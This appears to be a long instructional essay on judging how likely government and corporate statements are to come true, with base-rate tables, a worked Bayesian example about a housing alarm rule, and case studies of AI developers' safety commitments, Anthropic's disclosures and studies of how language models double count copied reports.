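Some governments set targets they expect to beat. In December 2020, Xi Jinping announced that China would have at least 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030. China passed that level in July 2024, more than five years early. India promised in 2015 that sources other than fossil fuels would make up 40% of its electricity capacity by 2030, and it reached that share in 2021. These targets were already too low as forecasts, so a forecaster who discounted them because governments often miss targets would have been even further off.

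A modest target protects a government from embarrassment and lets it celebrate an early success. If a government has a history of beating its targets, a forecaster should treat a new one as closer to a minimum than to a central estimate. This applies only to targets of the same kind, since a country can build solar farms faster than planned and still miss its goals for cutting emissions.

Governments also do things they never said they would do. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a line of defence in the Pacific that left out South Korea. The United States had no defence treaty with South Korea, but it went to war to defend it that June. Studies of alliance reliability start from treaties, so they don't count cases like this one.

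Governments can hide routine policy as well as military plans. Horn, Reinhart and Trebesch (2021), in *China's Overseas Lending*, compiled records of thousands of Chinese loans and grants and found that about half of China's lending to developing countries was missing from the standard international debt statistics. Some central banks have also kept their currencies fixed without saying so. Silence is good evidence of inaction when a government would want credit for acting, as with a popular subsidy, but weak evidence when publicity would alarm an enemy or anger voters.

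### Rates for each kind of statement

| Kind of statement | Sample | What counted | Result | How far it transfers to a new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election pledges | 8,547 pledges by governing parties in 12 democracies | At least partly kept | 59% | It transfers well to specific pledges by national governments in similar democracies, after an adjustment for coalitions. |
| Alliance commitments, 1816–1944 | Defence, offence and non-aggression pacts whose conditions applied | Ally acted as promised | 74.5% | It is a weak guide to modern treaties, which have vaguer terms. |
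| Defence pacts, 1816–2003 | 102 tests in wars between states | Ally joined the war | 41% overall, 14% after 1945 | It suits cases where an attack has already happened, but says little about alliances that deter attacks. |
| Human rights treaties | 166 countries over nearly 40 years | Conduct compared with what other factors predict | No single rate | The findings transfer only between countries with similar courts and similar freedom to campaign. |
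| G7 and G20 commitments | Commitments that researchers chose as priorities | Average score, with half credit for partial compliance | About 75% and 70% | They transfer to similar summit commitments, but are too high for questions that require full compliance. |
| Kyoto targets, 2008–12 | 36 countries that took full part | Emissions within the limit, including bought credits | 100%, or 75% without credits | It transfers poorly to demanding targets or to countries that can easily withdraw. |
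| US tariff threats | 49 threats and investigations, November 2024 to January 2026 | Carried out | About 25% | It applies to Trump's tariff threats and shouldn't be used for other leaders or for the overall tariff level. |
| Growth figures from autocracies | 184 countries of all kinds, 1992–2013 | Reported growth compared with night-time light | Overstated by up to 35% | It justifies some doubt about an autocracy's figures, but can't correct a single country's figure for a single year. |

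## Check how often companies do what they say

Governments rarely end up in court for breaking a promise, but companies sometimes do, depending on where they made the statement and who relied on it. A company that sells new shares to the American public first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. If that document contains an important falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over a blog post or an interview must show that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly. Breaking a voluntary pledge to a government usually carries no penalty.

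| Where the company makes the statement | Who can punish a false one | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement for new shares | Buyers of the shares, the SEC | An important falsehood or misleading omission (buyers need not prove intent) |
| Blog post or interview that investors rely on | Investors, the SEC | Usually that the company knew or was reckless |
| Advertising | Consumer protection agencies | That it would mislead a reasonable customer |
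| Large AI developer's account of how it follows its safety framework (California, since January 2026) | The state's attorney general | That it is materially false or misleading, and not a reasonable statement made in good faith |
| Voluntary pledge | Usually nobody | |

The SEC does not vouch for what companies file. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". A filing still deserves extra weight because the company could face consequences later if the filing is false.

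Companies also have a legal incentive to warn of risks. Shareholders may sue over a danger the company left out, but seldom over one that never materialised. A long list of risks in a filing is therefore weak evidence that any one of them is likely. A reassuring statement of fact in the same document is stronger evidence that what it says is true. Opinions and forecasts fall in between, because they can be honest and still turn out to be wrong.

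The threat of punishment doesn't stop every false claim. In March 2024 the SEC announced a settlement with Delphia, an investment adviser that had claimed in its filings and on its website from 2019 to 2023 that it used AI and its clients' data to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. If a similar firm saw a 20% chance of being caught, the expected cost of such a penalty would be only $45,000, which a few new clients might cover.

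### Pledges without a test

In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, their trade association, promising to run their companies for the benefit of workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita, two legal scholars, contacted the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said their board of directors had not voted on it. A chief executive planning a major change in how the company was run would normally have taken it to the board.

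In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita examined the governance documents of more than 130 signatories. Companies that updated their governance guidelines by the end of 2020 generally did nothing to improve the standing of workers or other groups. When shareholders proposed putting the statement into practice, most of the companies replied that it didn't require any changes, and none accepted that it did.

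These documents show only declared policy, so some signatories may still have begun to treat their workers better. Many also said they were already serving all these groups before they signed. If so, the statement still gave a forecaster no reason to expect them to change.

Climate targets are easier to check because they have a number and a date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 stopped reporting on them. The success rate is 88% among companies that reported a result, but only 61% if those that stopped reporting count as failures. The true rate is probably between the two, since companies have more reason to keep quiet about a failure than a success. Even the successes should count for somewhat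 less, because the companies reported their own emissions and the pandemic cut activity in the final year.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether companies were penalized for missing their targets. Companies had received better press coverage and environmental ratings when they announced the targets, but those that missed them saw no clear drop in either, or in their share price. A company could therefore gain from announcing a target it had little intention of meeting.

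### Earnings guidance that aims low

Many listed companies publish earnings guidance, a forecast of their own profits over the next quarter or year. Their share price often falls if profits fall short of expectations, so they have a reason to forecast low. In *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers' expectations?*, Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker (2014) compared forecast ranges with the profits that followed. They found that managers' real expectations were often close to the top of the range, so if a company forecasts earnings of $1.00 to $1.10 a share, $1.10 may be a better estimate than $1.05.

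Stock analysts rely heavily on this guidance, and their own forecasts also tend to be too low by the time results come out. In a typical quarter, about three-quarters of S&P 500 companies beat analysts' estimates, according to the data company FactSet. If the estimates were unbiased, we would expect about half to beat them. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) found that analysts often start the year too optimistic and then lower their forecasts to a level the company can beat, especially when the company or its managers are about to sell shares.

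A company can be cautious about next quarter's profits and far too optimistic about a new product, so a record of beating its own profit forecasts is very weak evidence that its launch dates are reliable. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small paid service in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor safety.

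### What AI developers promised governments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

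OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average for all 16 companies was a little over half. The average was lowest for protecting model weights, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so a company that scored zero may have strong protection or none. The scores measure how much of its compliance a company has shown publicly, so they are a poor estimate of how often companies break their word.

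Companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen agreed to publish a framework explaining how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models, and four more joined afterwards. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, so at most 12 of the 20 (60%) had met the deadline.

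One of the 12 was a draft from xAI, Musk's AI company, which said it would issue a revised version within three months but took about six. If the draft doesn't count, the rate is at most 55%. These figures cover only publication, the easiest part of the commitment. Outsiders have much less evidence on whether a company follows its framework once a profitable model is ready.

### Broken promises and generous definitions

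In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" on safety, and OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups.

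OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so if its total later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be just 2% of that total. OpenAI also had until 2027 and published no yearly schedule, so nobody outside the company could show in 2024 that it had missed a target. Disbanding the team did, however, make it much less likely that OpenAI would keep the promise.

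Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Critics said the delay broke commitments Google had made to the White House and in Seoul. Google first said that an experimental release didn't need a card, although the public could already use the model. It later said that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside experts had tested the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and gave a similar reason, that it was not a "frontier" model.

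xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities. That may have been true, but nobody outside could judge the tests until the results appeared.

In both the Google and OpenAI cases, the dispute was about the meaning of a word that the company could interpret for itself. A forecaster who is asked whether a company will publish a safety report for its next model should check which releases the company thinks its promise covers. A report may be much less likely on launch day than within two months.

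### Anthropic's account of its own acceleration

Two cases from late 2026 show how much more an outsider can learn when a company opens its records, and how much stays hidden. Both involve Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A Claude model should check Anthropic's statements using the same steps it uses for a rival's.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that one way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but by a factor of less than 2.

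The company was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR read both versions and calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

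In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and it did not find that the company had lied about the danger. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then, but most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The public wording was therefore probably true, but it misled readers by hiding how close the judgment was.

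A figure just under a threshold deserves extra scrutiny when crossing it would bring the speaker new duties or awkward questions. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. A forecaster who had read only the public report in August might reasonably have given a 10% chance that the factor was 2 or more. One who had also read the private report would have given a much higher chance, perhaps 40%.

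METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The main public evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

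METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, but called this a subjective estimate. The assessment also covers a later date than the August report, so a factor of 2 in October doesn't prove the August figure wrong.

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Zinner compared successive versions of Anthropic's S-1 registration statement and found that the account of acceleration changed twice in 15 days.

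| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety report on its Claude Mythos 5.2 model | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
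| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But if a forecasting question were carelessly worded, the two statements would lead to opposite answers. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. An AI model that searched only the company's website on 12 November would have missed the decision.

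Legal liability doesn't by itself explain the franker wording, because the first version carried the same liability and lacked the admission. METR's assessment, published on 5 November between the two amendments, may have contributed, as may new internal data. The day before the second amendment, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold.

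The admission also wasn't clearly against Anthropic's interest. It could worry regulators, but faster research might please investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the first filing as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan. The admission is good evidence that Anthropic expected a large acceleration. It is weaker evidence of how large, because the company didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its research.

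### The six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as intended. No incident had prompted the decision.

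The announcement claims that pretraining has not started and that safety is the reason. The first claim is easier to believe. Many employees would know if it were false, and one of them could tell a journalist. A false statement about Anthropic's next product also carried more legal risk than it would have a year earlier, because the company had been listed since 19 November and investors who relied on the statement might be able to sue.

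The reason for the delay is harder to check. Suppose a company delaying for safety would say so 95% of the time, and a company delaying for another reason, such as late delivery of chips, would cite safety 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% estimate that safety was the real reason to about 70%. These figures are invented, but the second shouldn't be tiny, because a company gains from presenting any delay as caution. One such gain is in recruiting. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei recalls that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice.

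The company also reported moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that these employees came from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference (running finished models). A shortage of pretraining chips might have left the pretraining team idle, but it would not obviously have freed the other two. If the transfer happened as described, it makes the safety explanation more likely.

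Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued its other research, so it lost some of its lead but no immediate revenue. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but there was no sign that investors saw the delay as a heavy loss.

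The company accepted a loss by delaying, but it did not bind itself to extend the delay. Amodei said that the delay would last longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, but Anthropic itself will judge that progress. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions to slow down.

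A company's sacrifice may still change very little. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting to train a model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the delay because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, and some of what the company learns will improve the model when training starts.

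Anthropic also made a smaller-sounding promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland's group projects that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment, so a forecaster has to multiply the projected delay by the chance that the wait lasts.

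Lifland's group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, which gives it a motive to describe a six-week delay as inadequate. But its estimate of two to three days is for how long the delay postpones the danger, which is a different question from Amodei's. A delay that long can hurt a company in a close race even if it does little to postpone the danger, so Anthropic's willingness to accept it is still evidence of sincerity.

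The delay also went further than Anthropic's S-1 had suggested. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that it had played down its willingness to pay for safety. A forecaster who took that reading as settled policy would have underestimated the chance of a voluntary delay.

### What outside access adds

Without METR, the public would not have known that the private version of the August report was less certain than the published one. From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed staff and saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Anthropic may also be more careful in future statements, since it now knows that an outsider may compare them with its records.

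Giving outside reviewers access can also lead a company to change a statement after publishing it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, then issued an updated review and said it expected the company to revise the public report accordingly.

The terms of access matter as much as the reviewer's reputation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review of the August report, relied entirely on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. Such a review can catch bad reasoning but can't detect facts the company left out of the internal report.

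For the acceleration study, METR saw much more but could publish less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers could see where the public argument was incomplete, but had to trust METR about what was missing. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

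Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself. Its work ended before the training delay, so it can't confirm the delay either. Amodei had compared METR's role to that of bank regulators, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators can call on serious government penalties and METR can't. METR's main power is to publish its disagreement, which works only if the company keeps giving it access and cares what readers think.

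A limited check can be much stronger evidence than the company's word. Suppose a developer would say its models are safe 95% of the time if they were, and 70% of the time if they were not. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and raises a 50% estimate that the models are safe to 58%. Now suppose an evaluator with good access agrees, and would do so 90% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. That multiplies the odds by another 4.5 and raises the estimate to 86%. If the evaluator had seen only documents the company wrote for it, it might agree with a false claim 60% of the time, and the estimate would reach only 67%.

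## Turn the statement into a probability and an answer

Once a forecaster has judged the speaker's incentives and looked up how often similar statements come true, they still have to combine the evidence without counting any of it twice. In an invented example, a housing ministry announces on 1 July that a rule requiring landlords to fit carbon monoxide alarms will be in force by 31 December. Two weeks later it publishes the final text of the rule, with a budget for inspectors, but the minister still has to sign the rule. The forecaster has to estimate the probability that it will be in force by the deadline.

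| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rules come into force within half a year 15% of the time | | 0.18 | 15% |
| The ministry announces the date | 4 | 0.71 | 41% |
| The ministry publishes a final text with a budget | 3 | 2.1 | 68% |

### Where the numbers come from

The 15% should come from a count of all similar rules, including those for which the ministry never announced a date. For example, if a public register lists 200 rules that reached the same stage in past years, and 30 were in force six months later, the rate is 15%.

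The ministry had promised a date for 24 of the 30 rules that came into force in time (80%) and for 34 of the 170 that did not (20%). Dividing 80% by 20% gives the ratio of 4.

The ratio of 3 comes from the 58 announced rules alone. Within a month of the announcement, the ministry had published a final text and a budget for 15 of the 24 rules that met the deadline (63%) and 7 of the 34 that missed it (21%). Of these 22 rules, 15 (68%) were on time.

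Working out this last ratio from all 200 rules would make it too high. Ministries mostly publish texts for rules they have announced, so the final estimate would count some of the announcement's evidence twice. Suppose the ministry also published a text for 1 of the 6 unannounced rules that came into force and for 4 of the 136 that did not. The ratio from all 200 rules would then be about 8, and the final estimate would be 85%.

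Most forecasters won't have such a register and will have to estimate the two percentages behind each ratio. The harder one to estimate is usually how often a ministry announces a date that it then misses, because few people keep lists of missed deadlines. The speaker's incentives and the consequences of being wrong are the best guide to it.

### If a number is wrong

The final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the two ratios, so an error of the same proportion in any of the three has the same effect. If one of them should be half as large, the estimate falls from 68% to 51%. If one should be twice as large, the estimate rises to 81%. Halving or doubling the starting odds means starting from a probability of 8% or 26%.

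Errors can also add up. If, for example, optimism about the ministry has made the starting odds and both ratios twice as high as they should be, the right answer is 21%.

A short record also adds error. If the register listed only 20 similar rules and 3 had come into force, the observed rate would still be 15%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 36%. The final estimate would then range from 39% to 87%, so "about two in three" is a fairer summary of the evidence than "67.9%".

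### Counting the statement twice

A forecaster might instead start from the record of announced deadlines. Ministries in this example met 24 of 58, or about 40%. That figure already includes the effect of the announcement, so multiplying the odds by 4 for the announcement, which gives 73%, would count it twice. The forecaster should multiply the 40% odds only by 3, for the published text, which gives 67%, almost the same as before.

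Published follow-through rates for governments and companies need the same care, since most of them describe what happened after a promise. If the right probability is 41%, forecasting 73% raises the expected Brier score from 0.24, the best achievable, to about 0.34.

Telling a model to "use Bayes' rule" doesn't prevent double counting and may make its forecasts worse. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts with four models from 2024 on 100 forecasting questions. Telling the models to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved the Brier score by 0.011, too little to rule out chance. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.03 and produced forecasts further from 50%, on average, than any other prompt. Double counting could explain this, but the study didn't test for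 the cause. A better prompt might ask the model to list each piece of evidence and note whether the starting rate already includes it.

Models can also give too little weight to their initial beliefs. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how far models kept to their initial answers after a tool or user suggested a different one. On arithmetic problems, the models gave their initial beliefs only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. A forecaster who gave the starting probability of 15% a weight of 0.4 would in effect start from 33% and finish at 86%. Arithmetic is very different from forecasting, so models may not make an error of this size when they estimate whether a ministry will meet its deadline.

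### Ten outlets quoting one spokesman

Ten outlets that quote the same spokesman on the alarm rule count as one statement, like the five news stories about the subsidy. Applying the ratio of 4 separately to just three of the ten outlets' articles would raise the estimate from 15% to 92%.

Copied news is common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample left out most of the collection and so missed many matches. Of the 150 matching pairs they labelled with an AI assistant's help, 52 used the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 8 reproduced the same press release or statement.

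Metales and colleagues also gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, labelled as one wire story | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
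| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Llama and phi4, the two small models, treated copies as confirmation even with a note that all the reports came from one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. It had accepted a single report 64% of the time, but its acceptance rate fell to zero for three copies of a story, which are just as strong evidence as one report. This was partly because it had to answer "true" or "false". When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note. All four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

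*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) found that 13 models trusted governments and newspapers more than individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference.

One remedy is to remove copies from the model's input. In a simulated news stream, showing the model only one report from each group of copies reduced its acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points, and reduced its acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points on average. But software that compares wording misses many copies. It matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals and none of the 200 articles that phi4 had reworded. Looking for new names in each article caught most of the AI rewrites, but only 17% of ordinary stories drawn from a shared source. For the alarm rule, the forecaster should trace each article to the person or document that the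 date came from.

### Reports that are partly independent

Some reports share a source without being copies. Suppose three officials at the housing ministry each tell a journalist that the rule is on schedule. Their statements count as one report if all three are repeating the same briefing note, but as more than one if each official has checked a different part of the work.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much more for reports that are each right 65% of the time (a ratio of about 1.9). They measured dependence as the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right. The last two columns apply their result to the alarm rule, before any other evidence is considered.

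| Correlation between the reports | Three agreeing reports are worth | Combined likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 reports | 6.4 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 reports | 2.9 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 reports | 2.2 | 28% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 report | 1.9 | 25% |

Even modest dependence removes much of the value of the extra reports. But counting every source only once discards evidence when the reports are partly independent, and Shao and colleagues found that an instruction to do so can make accurate models less accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. They followed it in all 744 cases where the reports were independent, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount agreeing reports. The instruction reduced its error by 0.030 when the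 reports were copies, but increased it by the same amount when they were independent.

The two stronger models did better with a different note, which explained that a copy adds nothing but separate reports from one source may add something. Their answers stayed almost exactly right. The prompts also told the models how dependent the reports were, which a news article never does. So the test showed that the best models can do the calculation when given the numbers, but not whether they can work out the dependence themselves.

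Medical reviewers face a similar problem when several papers describe one clinical trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models can give such papers too much credit even if they can recognise the shared trial. It also cites the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, which recommends linking the papers but keeping the useful information from each. A forecaster can likewise count the ten news articles as one statement about the date, while keeping any useful detail that only one of them mentions, such as that the minister hasn't signed the rule.

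### Conditions and short deadlines

Suppose the ministry had said that the rule would be in force by 31 December "provided the court upholds our powers", and suppose the court has a 75% chance of doing so. If the 68% comes from past rules that faced no such obstacle, and this rule can't take effect without the court's approval, the estimate becomes 0.75 × 68%, or 51%. If most of the past announcements had similar conditions, the 68% already includes some of this risk, and multiplying by the full 75% would count that part twice.

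The starting rate must also cover the same length of time as the forecast. If rules came into force at a steady pace, 15% in half a year would mean about 2.7% in a month. An announcement on 1 December with the same ratio of 4 would raise the chance of meeting the deadline to only about 10%, compared with 41% for the announcement in July.

The ratio might be higher in December, though, because a ministry with a month left should know whether the work is nearly finished. With a ratio of 20, the estimate would be 35%. The pace may not be steady either, since ministries often have new rules take effect at the start of a year. If this rule takes effect on 1 January, the ministry has missed its deadline by a day, and a forecast for 31 December resolves as "no".

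The estimate should also change when expected evidence doesn't appear. Of the 36 announced rules for which the ministry had published no final text and budget within a month, 9 met the deadline. If the housing ministry had published nothing by August, the estimate should have fallen from 41% to 25%.

### From a probability to an answer

The 68% is the chance that the rule will be in force. A reader may instead want to know whether anyone will enforce it or whether rented homes will have alarms, and answering those questions requires different evidence.

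| Level | Claim about the alarm rule | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Said | The ministry announced that the rule would be in force by 31 December | The announcement |
| Enacted | The rule is law | The signed text and its start date |
| Enforced | Inspectors check homes and fine landlords | Inspection records, fines and court cases |
| Observed | Rented homes have working alarms | Surveys of homes |

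If there is a 50% chance that inspectors will start issuing fines within a year of the rule taking effect, the chance that the rule meets its deadline and fines follow within a year is only 34%. But many landlords may fit alarms before anyone forces them to, so compliance doesn't always depend on enforcement.

A user who asks "What is the ministry's policy on alarms?" wants the declared policy. The model should report it, attribute it to the ministry, and add that the rule is not yet law. An unrequested forecast would distract from that answer. If the user asks whether landlords will have to fit alarms by January, they want to know what will happen, so the model should give a probability.

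Models easily lose attribution when they rewrite a source. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools for journalists, found that models turned concerns quoted in news articles into their own assertions. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, describes the same failure when AI systems store notes for later use. The notes keep the claim but omit who made it, how sure they were and when it was true. In Kwon's tests, a word list caught only about half of the hedges and attributions, while asking a language model one question about the text caught 17 percentage points more of the hedges and 15 points more of the attributions. A forecasting system should therefore store the speaker and the date with every claim, so that "the ministry said in July that the rule would be in force by 31 December" does not become "the rule is in force from 31 December".

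Suppose a user asks how likely it is that landlords will have to fit alarms by the end of the year. A poor answer would be:

> Landlords must fit carbon monoxide alarms by 31 December. Ten news outlets have confirmed the change, and the government is funding inspections to enforce it.

This treats a plan as law, counts one spokesman as ten sources, and takes a budget as proof of enforcement. It also gives no probability, although the user asked for one. A better answer would be:

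> The rule is likely to be in force by 31 December, with about a two in three chance. The housing ministry announced that date on 1 July and has since published the final text and a budget for inspectors, but the minister still has to sign the rule. Ministries have met only about 40% of deadlines like this, but the published text makes this one more likely to be met than most. Even if the rule starts on time, inspections may take longer to begin.

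An answer can also be too cynical. "The government claims it will act, but such promises are often broken" is true, but it omits the final text and doesn't tell the user whether the chance of action is 10% or 70%.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, supports much of this approach. In one example, a user asks why a fictional company, Acme, wants to buy another. The model should attribute the possible reasons to reports and add that neither company has officially confirmed the deal. It would violate the spec by stating Acme's motive as fact or by dismissing everything as speculation. But even an official explanation would not establish the real motive, because Acme would probably give investors an attractive reason either way.

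Forecasters give numerical probabilities, but the *Model Spec* says that models should by default express uncertainty in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. The better answer above complies because the user asked how likely the rule was to take effect. If the user had only asked whether it would take effect, the model would say "probably", which one reader might take to mean 55% and another 90%. It could still mention that ministries met about 40% of similar deadlines, since that figure describes the past and not the model's confidence.

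Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should keep its confidence in line with the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position. Claude can therefore disagree with an official body, but an official position is often good evidence in itself, especially when the body has expertise and little to gain from misleading people.

These guidelines are themselves declared policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and it has changed the document since 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a user's assumption that a rule is already law.

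### Does discounting officials take sides?

The housing minister's supporters might object that a model has sided with the opposition if it gives the announced deadline a 41% chance. This complaint is hard to settle by appealing to a definition of bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on what counts as political bias in AI, and that a model focused on accuracy can look biased when the facts favour one side.

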